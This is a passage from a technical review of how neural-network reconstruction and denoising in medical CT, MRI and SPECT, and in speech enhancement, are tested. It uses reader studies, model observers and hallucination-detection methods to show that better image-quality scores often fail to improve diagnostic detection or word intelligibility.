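| Lesions classified correctly, of 161 | 129 | 108 |

The radiologists rated the look of the low-dose images higher, and the computed metric also favoured them, but all three task results favoured the standard images. The radiologists were also less confident about individual lesions at the low dose. Asking readers about a particular lesion is evidently more useful than asking about overall quality, which is what the readers in most clearance files had to judge.

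Of the 161 lesions, 34 were benign, so not every missed lesion was a missed cancer. Jensen and colleagues identified a difference in detection only among lesions of 5 mm or less, and concluded that the low-dose images preserved detection of larger ones. But subtracting the small lesions from the totals shows that the radiologists found all 96 larger lesions at the standard dose and 89 at the low dose. This loss is smaller but may still be real.

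The study can't show what caused the loss, because the dose and the algorithm changed together. The network might have erased lesions, or the low-dose scan might never have captured them well enough.

### Separating the dose from the algorithm

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that the lower dose was mostly responsible. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, lowered the dose without using a neural network. Radiology Business reported that radiologists found 97% of lesions at the standard dose and 82% when the dose was cut by more than half. Iterative reconstruction did not make up for the loss. The 15-point drop is about the same as the 14-point drop in the 2022 study, although the patients and doses differed.

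A direct answer requires testing both algorithms at each dose. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (2025), Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues scanned 44 people with known liver metastases three times after a single injection of contrast agent. They reconstructed every scan with GE's network at its highest strength and with ASiR-V, the older GE method used for comparison in GE's clearance files. Two radiologists read the images in random order without knowing the dose or the algorithm. The table gives the share of lesions that at least one radiologist found.

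| Dose | All 348 lesions: ASiR-V / network | 233 lesions of 10 mm or less: ASiR-V / network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% / 83.0% | 79.4% / 79.0% |
| About 54% of standard | 63.8% / 65.2% | 55.8% / 54.9% |
| About 36% of standard | 57.8% / 58.9% | 43.8% / 45.1% |

The choice of algorithm made no significant difference at any dose, but radiologists found dozens fewer lesions when the dose was lowered, whichever algorithm was used. On average, the network cut image noise by 40% and raised the contrast-to-noise ratio by 67%, yet at the standard dose the radiologists found 289 lesions with each method.

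The result removes the most serious concern about the network but undermines a common reason for buying it. A hospital that lowered its dose because the network's images still looked clean would miss many small metastases. Timing may have contributed to the loss in detection, because the low-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the liver was a little less bright. At the lowest dose, the radiologists found 16 of the 64 lesions of 5 mm or less with the network and 21 with ASiR-V. This difference could be chance, or the network may make the smallest lesions harder to detect.

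Other studies are more favourable to the network. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the same scans of 121 patients with ASiR-V and with GE's network at three strengths. The senior of two readers counted 733 metastases with the network at high strength and 686 with ASiR-V, a significant difference. The junior reader's counts, 686 and 673, did not differ significantly. Counts alone are weak evidence because some of the extra lesions may be false positives, but the researchers also looked at patients in whom both readers found more lesions with one method than with the other. A third radiologist and a consensus review, using other scans, confirmed an advantage for the network in ten patients and for ASiR-V in one, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance.

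Caruso, De Santis and colleagues (2023) also favoured the network in *Low-dose liver CT*. According to Njølstad and colleagues' summary, readers found 32 of 33 very small lesions with the network at the standard dose and 26 with iterative reconstruction, a difference of only six lesions. The most encouraging evidence on dose reduction comes from Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2022), who studied 154 people with 305 liver lesions in *Is it possible to use low-dose deep learning reconstruction*. They concluded that the network allowed a 50% dose cut, but that a 70% cut was too much for metastases smaller than 1 cm.

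Outside the liver, better-looking images have not reliably led to better detection either. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, three readers looked for blood clots in deep veins. All three rated the network's images better overall, but none of them detected clots significantly better or worse with those images.

Together, the liver studies provide little evidence that GE's network removes lesions that the older method would have shown at the same dose, and it may reveal a few more. Their results differ on how far a hospital can lower the dose, which depends on the size of the lesions it needs to detect.

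### Setting up a task-based test

A tester first defines the signal by specifying the type of lesion, its size, how faint it is and what surrounds it. The task's difficulty matters as much as its medical importance, because a task that is too easy or too hard hides differences between reconstructions, as it does in listening tests. To test a new algorithm, the tester compares its output with another reconstruction of the same raw data. To test a lower dose or a shorter scan, the tester compares the result with the usual full scan.

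The next step is to establish which lesions are real. In Njølstad and colleagues' trial, a third radiologist decided this using the standard-dose scans and all of each patient's earlier and later imaging. This is thorough, but relying partly on the standard-dose scans may slightly favour that dose. With artificially inserted lesions, researchers know exactly what is there, but the images are somewhat less realistic.

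Human readers should resemble the people who will use the images, because processing can help some readers and hurt others. *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* compared a network with iterative reconstruction for finding strokes. With the network, the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy explained below, rose from 0.844 to 0.888 for radiology residents but fell from 0.911 to 0.857 for neuroradiologists. This is consistent with information theory, since noise reduction can only help readers who don't already make full use of the data. The groups were small, and no single reader's result changed significantly. *Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes* also found that a network moved three readers' stroke scores closer to the reference, while a fourth reader overestimated with both methods.

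Readers shouldn't know which method produced an image or remember the patient from an earlier session. Kanan and colleagues left a month between reading sessions to make remembering less likely.

Finally, the tester needs a score that accounts for false alarms, because a reader who marks every speck will find every lesion. Testers usually ask readers to rate their confidence that each image contains a lesion, then calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of images with lesions that are correctly flagged against the share of lesion-free images that are wrongly flagged, as the confidence threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a random image with a lesion gets a higher confidence score than a random image without one.

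For example, a reader gives scores of 5, 4 and 2 to three images with a lesion and 3, 1 and 1 to three without. The image with the lesion has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. In a simpler design, the reader sees one image of each kind and picks the one with the lesion. The share of correct answers also estimates the AUC.

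Counting false alarms can change the conclusion of a comparison. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared a newer network with an older one. The three readers did not find significantly more metastases with the newer network, but each had fewer false alarms (72 rather than 95, 133 rather than 166, and 39 rather than 71). Their average score on a measure that accounts for both missed metastases and false alarms rose from 0.797 to 0.842.

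### Replacing the reader with a formula

Human readers are slow, so researchers often use a model observer for the early rounds of testing. One widely used type is the channelized Hotelling observer (CHO), which works in four steps:

1. It applies a small set of filters, called channels, to the image f. Each responds to detail of a certain coarseness, roughly as human vision does. The result is a short list of numbers, v = Uᵀf, where each column of U is one channel.
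2. From many images with and without the lesion, it computes the average difference between the two lists, Δv̄, and the covariance matrix K, which records how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together.
3. It computes a weight for each channel, w = K⁻¹Δv̄, and gives each image the score t = wᵀv. A higher score means that a lesion is more likely.
4. It summarises its performance as a detectability index, d′, where d′² = Δv̄ᵀK⁻¹Δv̄. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUC = ½ + ½ erf(d′/2), where erf is the error function found in most statistical software.

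The matrix K matters because when the noise in two channels is correlated, the observer can use one channel to cancel part of the noise in the other. Suppose the lesion adds 1 unit to the first channel and nothing to the second, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. With the first channel alone, d′ is 1. If the noise in the two channels has a correlation of 0.6, using both channels raises d′ to 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25.

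A CHO works on the processed images themselves, whereas the phantom formula combines separate measurements of blur and noise. The CHO therefore captures a network's effect on both the lesion and the noise. With a single channel, d′ is the lesion's strength divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A lesion of strength 6 in noise of 3 gives a d′ of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. If a network cuts the noise to 1 but also cuts the lesion to 1.5, the image looks three times smoother, but d′ falls to 1.5 and the AUC to 0.86.

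### Better scores without better detection

Something close to this happened in a study of heart scans. In SPECT imaging, a patient receives a radioactive tracer and a camera maps where it collects. Heart muscle with a poor blood supply takes up less tracer and appears as a dim patch, called a perfusion defect. *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* describes a simulated trial of four defect types in 4,800 virtual patients, each with a different body. The researchers simulated scans at 5% to 20% of the normal dose and trained networks to predict the normal-dose image by minimizing squared error. They then used a CHO to look for the defects.

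Denoising significantly improved RMSE and SSIM at every dose and for every defect type. It did not significantly change the AUC in any of those cases. To find out why, the researchers split d′² into a sum over independent patterns of noise:

d′² = Σ αₘ² / λₘ

where αₘ is the strength of the defect in pattern m and λₘ is the variance of the noise in that pattern. The networks had lowered λ, which helps detection, but they had also lowered α by making the defect look more like healthy muscle. The second effect was slightly stronger, so d′ fell. In some of the example images, real defects disappeared entirely.

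The patients were virtual and no human read the images, but earlier studies had found that this type of CHO performs like human readers on this task at about a tenth of the normal dose. The result is also a clear case of an optimization artefact, because the defect had no special weight in the training score.

Some of the same researchers then changed the training score. Rahman, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *DEMIST*, added a second term to the loss:

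L = L_fidelity + λL_task

The first term is the usual squared error. The second applies a CHO's channels at the site of the defect and penalises any difference between their outputs for the denoised and the normal-dose image. λ sets the balance between the terms. Rahman and colleagues inserted artificial defects into real scans from 338 patients without defects and tested the method on them. Images denoised with this method gave a significantly higher AUC than both the unprocessed low-dose images and those denoised by a network trained on squared error alone.

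Changing the loss improved detection, which is good evidence that the choice of loss caused much of the original problem. It is weaker evidence that doctors would find more defects, because the model observer that judged the images used channels of the same general kind as the loss function. The test therefore partly measured what the training had optimized. A model observer can become a perceptual proxy, as PESQ did for speech. Human readers, or a model observer of a different design, would be a more independent check.

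In *One Step Is Optimal*, Sereda and Jha (2026) trained three networks in three ways on low-dose abdominal CT scans, repeating each combination three times. Networks trained on full-dose targets gained about 4 dB in PSNR, and their SSIM rose from 0.88 to about 0.93. Sereda and Jha then used a channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) to measure the detectability (d′) of artificial lesions at three contrasts. For the brightest lesions, 160 Hounsfield units above the background, d′ fell in all 27 runs, by 7 to 8% on average.

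This loss would make no practical difference to finding such a lesion, because d′ was about 6 to begin with and, by the formula above, the AUC was over 0.9999 both before and after denoising. For the faintest lesions, at 40 units, the networks trained on full-dose targets raised d′ by about 2%, and the AUC stayed at about 0.86. Sereda and Jha point out that even the full-dose scan had a d′ only about 2% higher than the low-dose one, which left little to gain. The safest conclusion is that improving PSNR by 4 dB neither helped nor harmed performance on this task much.

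FDA staff scientists have studied the same question for MRI. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) placed either a short line or a pair of dots in the white matter of synthetic brains. They simulated a full scan and scans with 4.9-fold and 16.4-fold acceleration, and reconstructed the accelerated scans with and without a neural network. To test how much fine detail survived, they had a model observer distinguish the line from the dots. The observer was also a neural network, trained on signals that a human reader had identified without error.

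At 4.9-fold acceleration, the network raised PSNR from 28.4 to 33.9 dB and SSIM from 0.68 to 0.82. It also improved the model observer's performance on the shortest signals (4 and 5 mm), but the AUC was still about 25% lower than with the full scan for 4 mm signals and 5% lower for 5 mm signals. As with liver CT, the network did no harm at this level, but it could not fully make up for the missing data.

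Four non-physicians trained for the task also read 640 pairs of images with signals of 5 to 8 mm. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Acceleration and observer | Conventional | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9-fold, human readers | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 4.9-fold, model observer | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 16.4-fold, human readers | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 16.4-fold, model observer | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Yu and colleagues judged the model observer similar to human readers because every difference between them was within 0.1, a margin chosen in advance. That margin is wide enough to miss a difference in how much the network helps each of them. At 16.4-fold acceleration, human readers gained 7 points from the network and the model observer gained only 1, so the model may underestimate how much the network helps people. The validation did not include full scans or 4 mm signals, so the evidence for the losses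 of 25% and 5% comes only from the model. Before using a model observer to compare two methods, a tester should check that it matches human readers on the difference between the methods, as well as on each method separately.

### How many lesions a trial needs

Small trials can easily miss a loss that matters. Suppose that readers examine each lesion with the old method and with the new one. They find 7% of the lesions only with the old method and 2% only with the new one. The net loss is 5 percentage points. Lesions that readers find with both methods, or with neither, don't help to tell the methods apart. A standard formula for the number of lesions is

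n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

where p is the share of lesions on which the two readings disagree (0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09) and d is the net loss (0.05). The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning that four out of five such trials would detect the loss. The result is (0.588 + 0.249)² / 0.0025, or about 280 lesions.

Inconsistent reading quickly raises the number of lesions required. If readers find 12% of lesions only with the old method and 7% only with the new one, the net loss is still 5 percentage points, but the trial needs about 590 lesions.

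The trial needs still more lesions because those in the same patient share a body size, a liver and a scan, so they tend to be similar in difficulty. Njølstad and colleagues' patients had an average of 7.9 lesions each, so 280 lesions would come from only about 35 people. A common correction for this clustering multiplies the number of lesions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of lesions per patient and r is the correlation between them. With 7.9 lesions per patient and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.69, and the trial needs about 470 lesions from 60 people. In practice it would need somewhat more, because a few patients have far more lesions than the rest.

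Njølstad and colleagues planned for 235 lesions, assuming readers would find 95% of them at the standard dose. Readers found only 83%, which leaves more room for disagreement between readings. With 348 lesions, the estimated odds of detection with the network were 1.11 times those with ASiR-V (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.49). Starting from 83%, that range corresponds to detection rates of roughly 80% to 88%. A large loss from the network itself is therefore unlikely, but a loss of two or three percentage points remains possible.

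### Cost, narrow tasks and artificial lesions

The most common objection to these tests is their cost. In Njølstad and colleagues' trial, two radiologists each read 264 sets of images. At ten minutes per reading, the 528 readings would take 88 hours of specialists' time, not counting the time needed to establish the correct diagnoses. This is a burden for a small company but not an extraordinary one for a product that thousands of hospitals might use. Testing a lower dose also exposes participants to extra radiation. In this trial, the two additional scans together added about 90% of the dose of a standard scan. Comparing two algorithms on the same scan needs no extra radiation, as Kanan and colleagues' study shows.

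Model observers shift work from people to computers. Yu and colleagues generated more than 430,000 synthetic brain images, most of them to train the observer. Once the observer works, though, a developer can test many acceleration factors or software versions with little extra effort, and use human readers only for the final choice.

A more serious limit is that the tasks are narrow. A result for liver metastases on one manufacturer's scanner doesn't necessarily apply to lung nodules or to another company's network. Results also depend on which lesions a trial includes. In the liver studies, the losses were concentrated in lesions of 10 mm or less, so a trial with only larger lesions would have been easier to pass and much less informative.

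Artificial lesions make testing cheaper but may not be realistic. Sereda and Jha used smooth round spots, placed in uniform areas of the body at positions the observer knew. Radiologists have to search for irregular tumours beside blood vessels. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* found that a network improved human detection of faint 1 cm lesions in realistic phantoms, but every experiment used the same anatomical background, and the paper cautions that results may differ in others. A network might also process an artificial lesion unusually well or badly because nothing like it appeared in the training data.

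The stage at which the tester inserts the lesion also matters. Sereda and Jha added theirs to the finished low-dose image, which tests the denoiser but skips the scanner and the reconstruction. Rahman and colleagues altered the raw data, so their defects went through the reconstruction as real ones would. It makes sense to screen versions of the algorithm with lesions inserted in the raw data, then confirm the chosen version on patients whose later scans or biopsies show the true diagnosis.

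Even a well-designed task covers only the errors its designers thought of. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates task-based tests above fidelity scores and phantom measurements for judging neural networks, but notes that hallucinations are variable and often unpredictable. A CHO centred on one known spot gives no information about false details elsewhere in the image, and a radiologist counting liver metastases may have no reason to report a false detail in the bowel.

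## Searching for invented and deleted detail

Tests for a known lesion are unlikely to find errors elsewhere in the image. Suppose a network adds one false spot to every fiftieth scan, equally likely to appear anywhere in a 512 by 512 pixel image. A model observer that examines a 20 by 20 pixel square covers 1/655 of the image, so a false spot would land in the square about once in 33,000 scans.

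To find errors nobody predicted, a tester has to compare the whole output with a more reliable reference, usually a full-length or full-dose scan of the same patient. Radiologists first made this comparison by eye.

### False cartilage damage in a hip

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip. Radiologists in Bern injected contrast agent into the joint and scanned it in two ways during the same examination. The conventional scan took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The accelerated scan took a minute less and used Deep Resolve Boost, a neural network that Siemens sells with its MRI scanners.

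The conventional images showed an intact joint, but the accelerated images showed cartilage peeling away and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the thigh bone. The false damage continued through at least 11 consecutive images, as real damage would, so checking the next image would not have exposed it.

Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional scan as the truth and report no surgical check of the joint. The two scans also differed in more than the reconstruction, because the accelerated scan used pixels with about a quarter of the area. SNR in MRI is roughly proportional to the volume that each pixel represents and to the square root of the scan time, so the accelerated scan would have started with about a fifth of the conventional scan's SNR. The network therefore had far more noise to remove than the one-minute shorter scan alone would explain. The case report doesn't include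 a reconstruction of the accelerated data without the network, which would have helped to show how much of the false damage the network caused.

One patient can't show how often this happens. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of brain scans made with the same product. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and only the other images from the same examinations ruled disease out.

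The 84.8% includes artefacts that a radiologist would recognise, so it is not a hallucination rate. Some of the artefacts may not have come from the network. Siemens Healthineers warns users that removing noise can make known artefacts more noticeable, and that higher acceleration can move them to unexpected places. A study of a different AI method, *Deep learning-based acceleration of high-resolution compressed sense MR imaging of the hip*, is more reassuring. Both readers noted slightly more lesions with AI, but the total number of defects did not differ significantly from that on conventional images.

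### What the fastMRI challenges found

Radiologists had seen similar errors a few years earlier in two public contests. The organisers, from NYU Langone Health and Facebook's AI laboratory, removed part of the raw data from full MRI scans and gave contestants the rest. They then compared the contestants' reconstructions with the full images.

The 2019 contest used knee scans. Many entries were good at fourfold acceleration, but every entry began to miss abnormalities at eightfold. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020) shows a subtle abnormality visible in the full scan but in none of the accelerated reconstructions.

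In the next contest, on brain scans, the organisers asked radiologists to judge each entry on how well it showed disease rather than on its overall quality. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, describe 19 entries from eight groups. The organisers used SSIM, the computed similarity score, to select three finalists in each of three categories. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on 18 cases, with the full image for comparison.

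The finalists' average SSIM ranged from 0.942 to 0.964 in the two main categories, but the radiologists still found hallucinations. One fourfold entry contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An eightfold entry contained a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Another entry had a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). Some networks had turned an abnormality into a normal structure, which is especially dangerous because the reader sees neither the disease nor any sign that something is missing. Muckley and colleagues note that the images with hallucinations had high SSIM scores.

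SSIM was still a fair guide to which network was best overall. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best ranking to the finalist with the highest SSIM. AIRS Medical, the company behind SwiftMR, won all three categories with a network trained on SSIM. But SSIM also depended on things of no medical value. The full images had noise in the empty air around the head, so an entrant that set the air to nearly zero lost about 0.3 of its score. In 2019, one entrant had used an extra network just to put the noise back.

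In 2020, the organisers knew of no automated way to measure hallucinations, so the radiologists had to find them by eye. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (2025) still warns of invented and disappearing lesions at very high acceleration, and urges radiologists to evaluate these tools themselves. Researchers have since developed several methods that could make the search more systematic.

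### Looking for small changes with large effects

Antun and colleagues (2020) tested how easily a network can go wrong. Their method searches for a tiny change to the raw data that causes a large change in the image. In simplified form, the tester looks for the disturbance r that maximises

‖F(d + r) − F(d)‖, with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

where d is the measured data, F is the reconstruction and ε is a limit that keeps the disturbance too small to notice. The search resembles training, except that it leaves the network alone and adjusts r step by step. If the worst disturbance barely alters the image, the network is stable for that scan. If it produces a new dark patch, a little noise in a real scan might do something similar.

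Antun and colleagues showed that such instabilities are not rare, according to the summary by Kc and colleagues, the FDA scientists who later developed a different test. But the search is difficult, and it does not reveal which step of the reconstruction caused the problem. It also requires running the network repeatedly on altered raw data, which a developer can do but a hospital with a locked commercial scanner usually can't.

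The worst case may also be unrealistic, as Muckley and colleagues noted of some of the disturbances in such studies, although they still considered hallucinations a real concern. A stable network can also be inaccurate. If it returned the same healthy brain for every patient, it would be perfectly stable and would delete every tumour. Passing this test rules out one cause of false detail, but it doesn't show that the details in an image are true.

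### Mapping what the scanner could not measure

Bhadra and colleagues (2021) instead separated the part of an image that the data determine from the part that the network filled in. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels. The true values are 3 and 1, so the measurement is 4. A network that has learned that neighbouring pixels are usually alike returns 2 and 2. Both values are wrong, but checking the image against the raw data would not reveal the error because 2 and 2 also add up to 4.

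In simplified notation, the map of such errors is

h = (I − A⁺A)(m̂ − m)

where m̂ is the network's image, m is the true image and A is the operation that turns an image into data. A⁺ recovers as much of the image as the data determine, and I leaves an image unchanged. The first bracket therefore removes everything the scanner could measure and keeps only what it could not. In the two-pixel example, the error is −1 in one pixel and +1 in the other. These add up to zero, so the whole error appears in the map. A second map shows errors in the part that the data did determine, which point to faults such as a wrong model of the scanner.

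A developer can use the maps to see whether a false detail came from what the network learned or from poor use of the measurements. However, computing them requires the true image, so a developer can't use them for a patient who has had only an accelerated scan. It also requires an exact description of A, which outside evaluators often lack. The calculation can be very large. For an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a matrix with one row and one column per pixel has about 10 billion entries. Someone also has to decide how large a value on the map counts as a hallucination, and Kc and colleagues report that there is no universal rule for this.

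Iagaru and colleagues propose a way to estimate the risk without a true image. The software searches a collection of realistic images for those that could have produced the same measurements, within the noise. If two of them differ by a distance D, any single reconstruction must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. A large D is a sign that the scan is too short or the dose too low, whichever network does the reconstruction. The estimate depends on the collection, though. If none of its images show small lesions, the estimate will omit the risk of losing one.

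Another option is to run a generative network many times on the same data and mark where the results differ. Iagaru and colleagues caution that this can make a hallucination look like a high-confidence detail. A network that has learned the wrong thing may make the same mistake every time.

### Comparing small patches with a full scan

Kc and colleagues developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) to look for local differences between an AI image and a full scan of the same patient. It compares small patches because an error that covers a few dozen pixels hardly affects a score for the whole image. It also compares coarse and fine detail separately, because coarse shapes are nearly always right and the finest detail is mostly noise. Kc and colleagues found that the hallucinations in their images showed up mainly at the levels of detail in between.

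The method works in five steps:

1. The software takes a patch from the AI image and the matching patch from the full scan, typically 48 or 64 pixels wide.
2. A Fourier transform splits each patch into wave patterns, from coarse to fine.
3. The software groups patterns of similar fineness into rings and calculates how well the two patches agree in each ring.
4. It finds the point, moving from coarse to fine, at which agreement falls below a set level.
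5. It flags the patch if this happens too early, then moves on to the next patch.

The agreement in ring q is

FRC(q) = Σ f̂₁ f̂₂* / √( Σ|f̂₁|² · Σ|f̂₂|² )

where f̂₁ and f̂₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover all the patterns in the ring. A value of 1 means that the patterns match apart from their overall strength. A value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

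The tester has to choose two thresholds. One is the level of agreement, which Kc and colleagues set at 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. The other defines what counts as "too early". To set it, an expert marks known hallucinations in a few images, and the software records where agreement fails in each marked patch. The threshold goes just above the highest of these values. For example, if agreement failed at 28%, 31% and 34% of the finest detail that the pixels can hold, the software would flag any new patch in which agreement failed at or below about 34%. Raising this threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms.

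For CT, the experts marked false plaques, indentations and distortions in five images. The resulting threshold also caught other kinds of error, including merged structures, lost detail and patches of fat that the network had made as dark as air. Radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places, so the darkened fat could lead to a misdiagnosis.

### What sFRC found

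The CT experiment compared two networks that enlarge images from a quarter of the normal resolution. Developers train such networks partly by rewarding output that looks realistic enough for a separate network to classify it as real. As a stress test, the test images were sharper than the training images.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | Patches flagged, of 12,032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional enlargement | 32.9 dB | 0.818 | 39.0% |
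| SRGAN | 33.7 dB | 0.860 | 787 (6.5%) |
| SR-WGAN, a newer design | 36.1 dB | 0.878 | 901 (7.5%) |

SR-WGAN scored better than SRGAN on both computed metrics but had more flagged patches. On smoother images like those in the training data, it again scored higher and had more flagged patches (502 against 451). The extra patches do not prove that SR-WGAN invents more detail, because Kc and colleagues had set the threshold on SRGAN's output and found at least one false alarm among SR-WGAN's patches. The safer conclusion is that PSNR gains of more than 2 dB did not reduce false detail as a developer might have expected.

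The MRI experiment used a network trained on adults and tested it on brain scans of children.

| Reconstruction | Share of the data used | Patches flagged, of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Fourier transform | All | 2 (0.010) |
| Plain Fourier transform | One half | 22 (0.112) |
| Plain Fourier transform | One third | 60 (0.306) |
| Hand-written prior | One third | 42 (0.214) |
| Neural network | One third | 43 (0.219) |

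With a third of the data, the network did better than the plain reconstruction and about as well as the older method with a hand-written prior. But it had about twice as many flagged patches as a plain reconstruction from half the data, and more than 20 times as many as one from all the data. These counts agree with the limit that information theory sets on processing. The network's SSIM was 0.93, only slightly below the full scan's 0.96, so SSIM barely reflected the large difference in flagged patches.

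Not all flagged patches are hallucinations in the sense of plausible errors. Conventional enlargement had by far the most flagged patches in the CT experiment because it blurs the image, and a radiologist can see the blur. The formula measures only how faithful a patch is, so a fair comparison needs an expert to decide which flagged patches would fool a reader. Kc and colleagues had a medical officer do this for the four MRI images. Nearly all the flagged patches contained a real anomaly, such as a missing sulcus or thickened grey matter, though some of the losses might not matter for a particular diagnosis.

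The experiments were also small. All 188 CT test images came from one patient, and so did the five images used to set the threshold. The MRI results came from four images. The experiments show that the method can find errors, but not how often commercial products make them.

### What sFRC can miss

A hallucination that spreads over several patches may be too weak in each one for sFRC to flag it. In the CT experiment, sFRC missed several false details in one image but caught them a few slices later, so it works better on a stack of images than on a single one. It also missed some errors in the MRI scans, and Bhadra's maps missed some of the same ones, though the two methods agreed on most of the others.

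sFRC could pass a patch from which the network has deleted a faint lesion. If the network restores the rest of the patch perfectly, and the lesion's pattern is unrelated to the rest, the agreement in a ring is √(S/(S + E)), where E is the energy the lesion contributes to the ring and S is the energy from the rest of the patch. The agreement falls to 0.5 only when E is three times S, and it is still 0.95 when E is a tenth of S. A faint lesion beside a blood vessel contributes much less than three times S. An evaluator therefore needs a test with faint lesions as well as a search for unexpected errors.

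The method also requires a full scan for comparison, so radiologists can't use it to check a current patient's images. It may give false alarms when used on denoising software, because random noise also lowers the agreement it measures.

Developers can get comparison images inexpensively from the fastMRI project, which has published thousands of full brain scans. They can remove part of the data from each scan, reconstruct an image from the rest, and compare it with the image from the full scan. Muckley and colleagues caution that a scan shortened on a computer may differ from one that was actually acquired faster, so the final test should use real accelerated scans.

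If experts find no serious hallucination in n independent scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 scans with no serious hallucination, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits apply only to patients like those in the test. Granstedt and colleagues recommend using images from patients whose follow-up has established the diagnosis. They also recommend testing several tasks, because a network can improve performance on one task while worsening it on another.

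### When speech enhancement changes the words

A hearing aid's mask can delete the "s" from "cats", but it can't turn the word into "caps", as generative speech enhancement can. A generative network learns what clean speech sounds like and produces new speech to fit the noisy recording. If noise covers a consonant, the network can fill the gap with a clear consonant that the talker never said.

*PASE* (2025) distinguishes linguistic hallucinations, which change what the talker said, from acoustic hallucinations, which change the talker's voice. Either could mislead a listener, but in a conversation with a doctor, a wrong word is likely to do more harm than a changed voice.

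*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) measured how many words can still be recognised after enhancement. Five research networks processed 30 recordings with an SNR between −2.5 and 10 dB. Predictive networks estimate the clean speech directly, a generative network produces it in steps starting from noise, and hybrids combine the two. Twenty listeners each typed what they heard in three recordings per version. Two speech recognisers also transcribed the recordings. Parakeet is a strong one, trained on about 120,000 hours of speech, and QuartzNet is a small, older type. The table gives the percentage of words transcribed correctly, with a deduction for invented words, and the percentage of phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words) that another program found unchanged.

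| Version | Words, listeners | Words, Parakeet | Words, QuartzNet | Phonemes | Predicted quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 95.1 | 97.0 | 94.6 | – | 4.59 |
| Noisy, unprocessed | 85.6 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 1.91 |
| Predictive (NCSN++M) | 81.2 | 89.8 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 2.80 |
| Predictive (SE-Mamba) | 77.7 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 3.07 |
| Hybrid (StoRM) | 76.7 | 85.6 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 3.17 |
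| Hybrid (SB-SGMSE+) | 76.1 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 76.6 | 3.04 |
| Generative (SGMSE+) | 69.0 | 73.4 | 59.7 | 70.0 | 3.46 |

All five networks raised the predicted quality, but listeners understood fewer words from every network's output than from the noisy recording. The generative network had the best quality score and also increased listeners' errors the most, from about 14% in noise to 31% with its output. The phoneme score and ESTOI, the computed intelligibility metric, also rose with every network, so a developer who relied on either would have concluded that the speech had become easier to understand.

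The listeners were not hearing-aid users, and they could pause and replay the recordings. People with hearing loss struggle more with noise, so they may gain from processing that harms other listeners, as they did in the trial by Diehl and colleagues. With 60 transcriptions per version, the small differences among the middle three networks may be due to chance, but the generative network's 17-point fall is much harder to explain by chance.

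Listening tests can have the same weakness as the computed quality score. In the *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025), listeners rated the overall quality of each clip without hearing the original, and they preferred some generative entries to the best conventional one. The organisers suggest that such a test can hardly penalise wrong words as long as the speech sounds natural, and they call for a new listening protocol that accounts for content. Until then, they recommend adding a measure such as the share of characters that a speech recogniser transcribes correctly.

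### Why a strong recogniser can hide the damage

Speech recognisers are an easy way to check for changed words, but the choice of recogniser can reverse the result. QuartzNet, which is poor at recognising noisy speech, did better on every enhanced version than on the noisy one, so its results would have wrongly suggested that all five networks helped. Parakeet's results correctly showed that all five did harm, and ranked the versions exactly as the listeners did.

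But Parakeet also understated how much people struggled. It got 87% of the words right with SE-Mamba's output, while the listeners got 78%. Parakeet was trained on a lot of noisy speech and, like listeners, can use context to fill in a deleted sound. It may therefore transcribe "She has two cats" correctly even when an "s" is missing from the audio.

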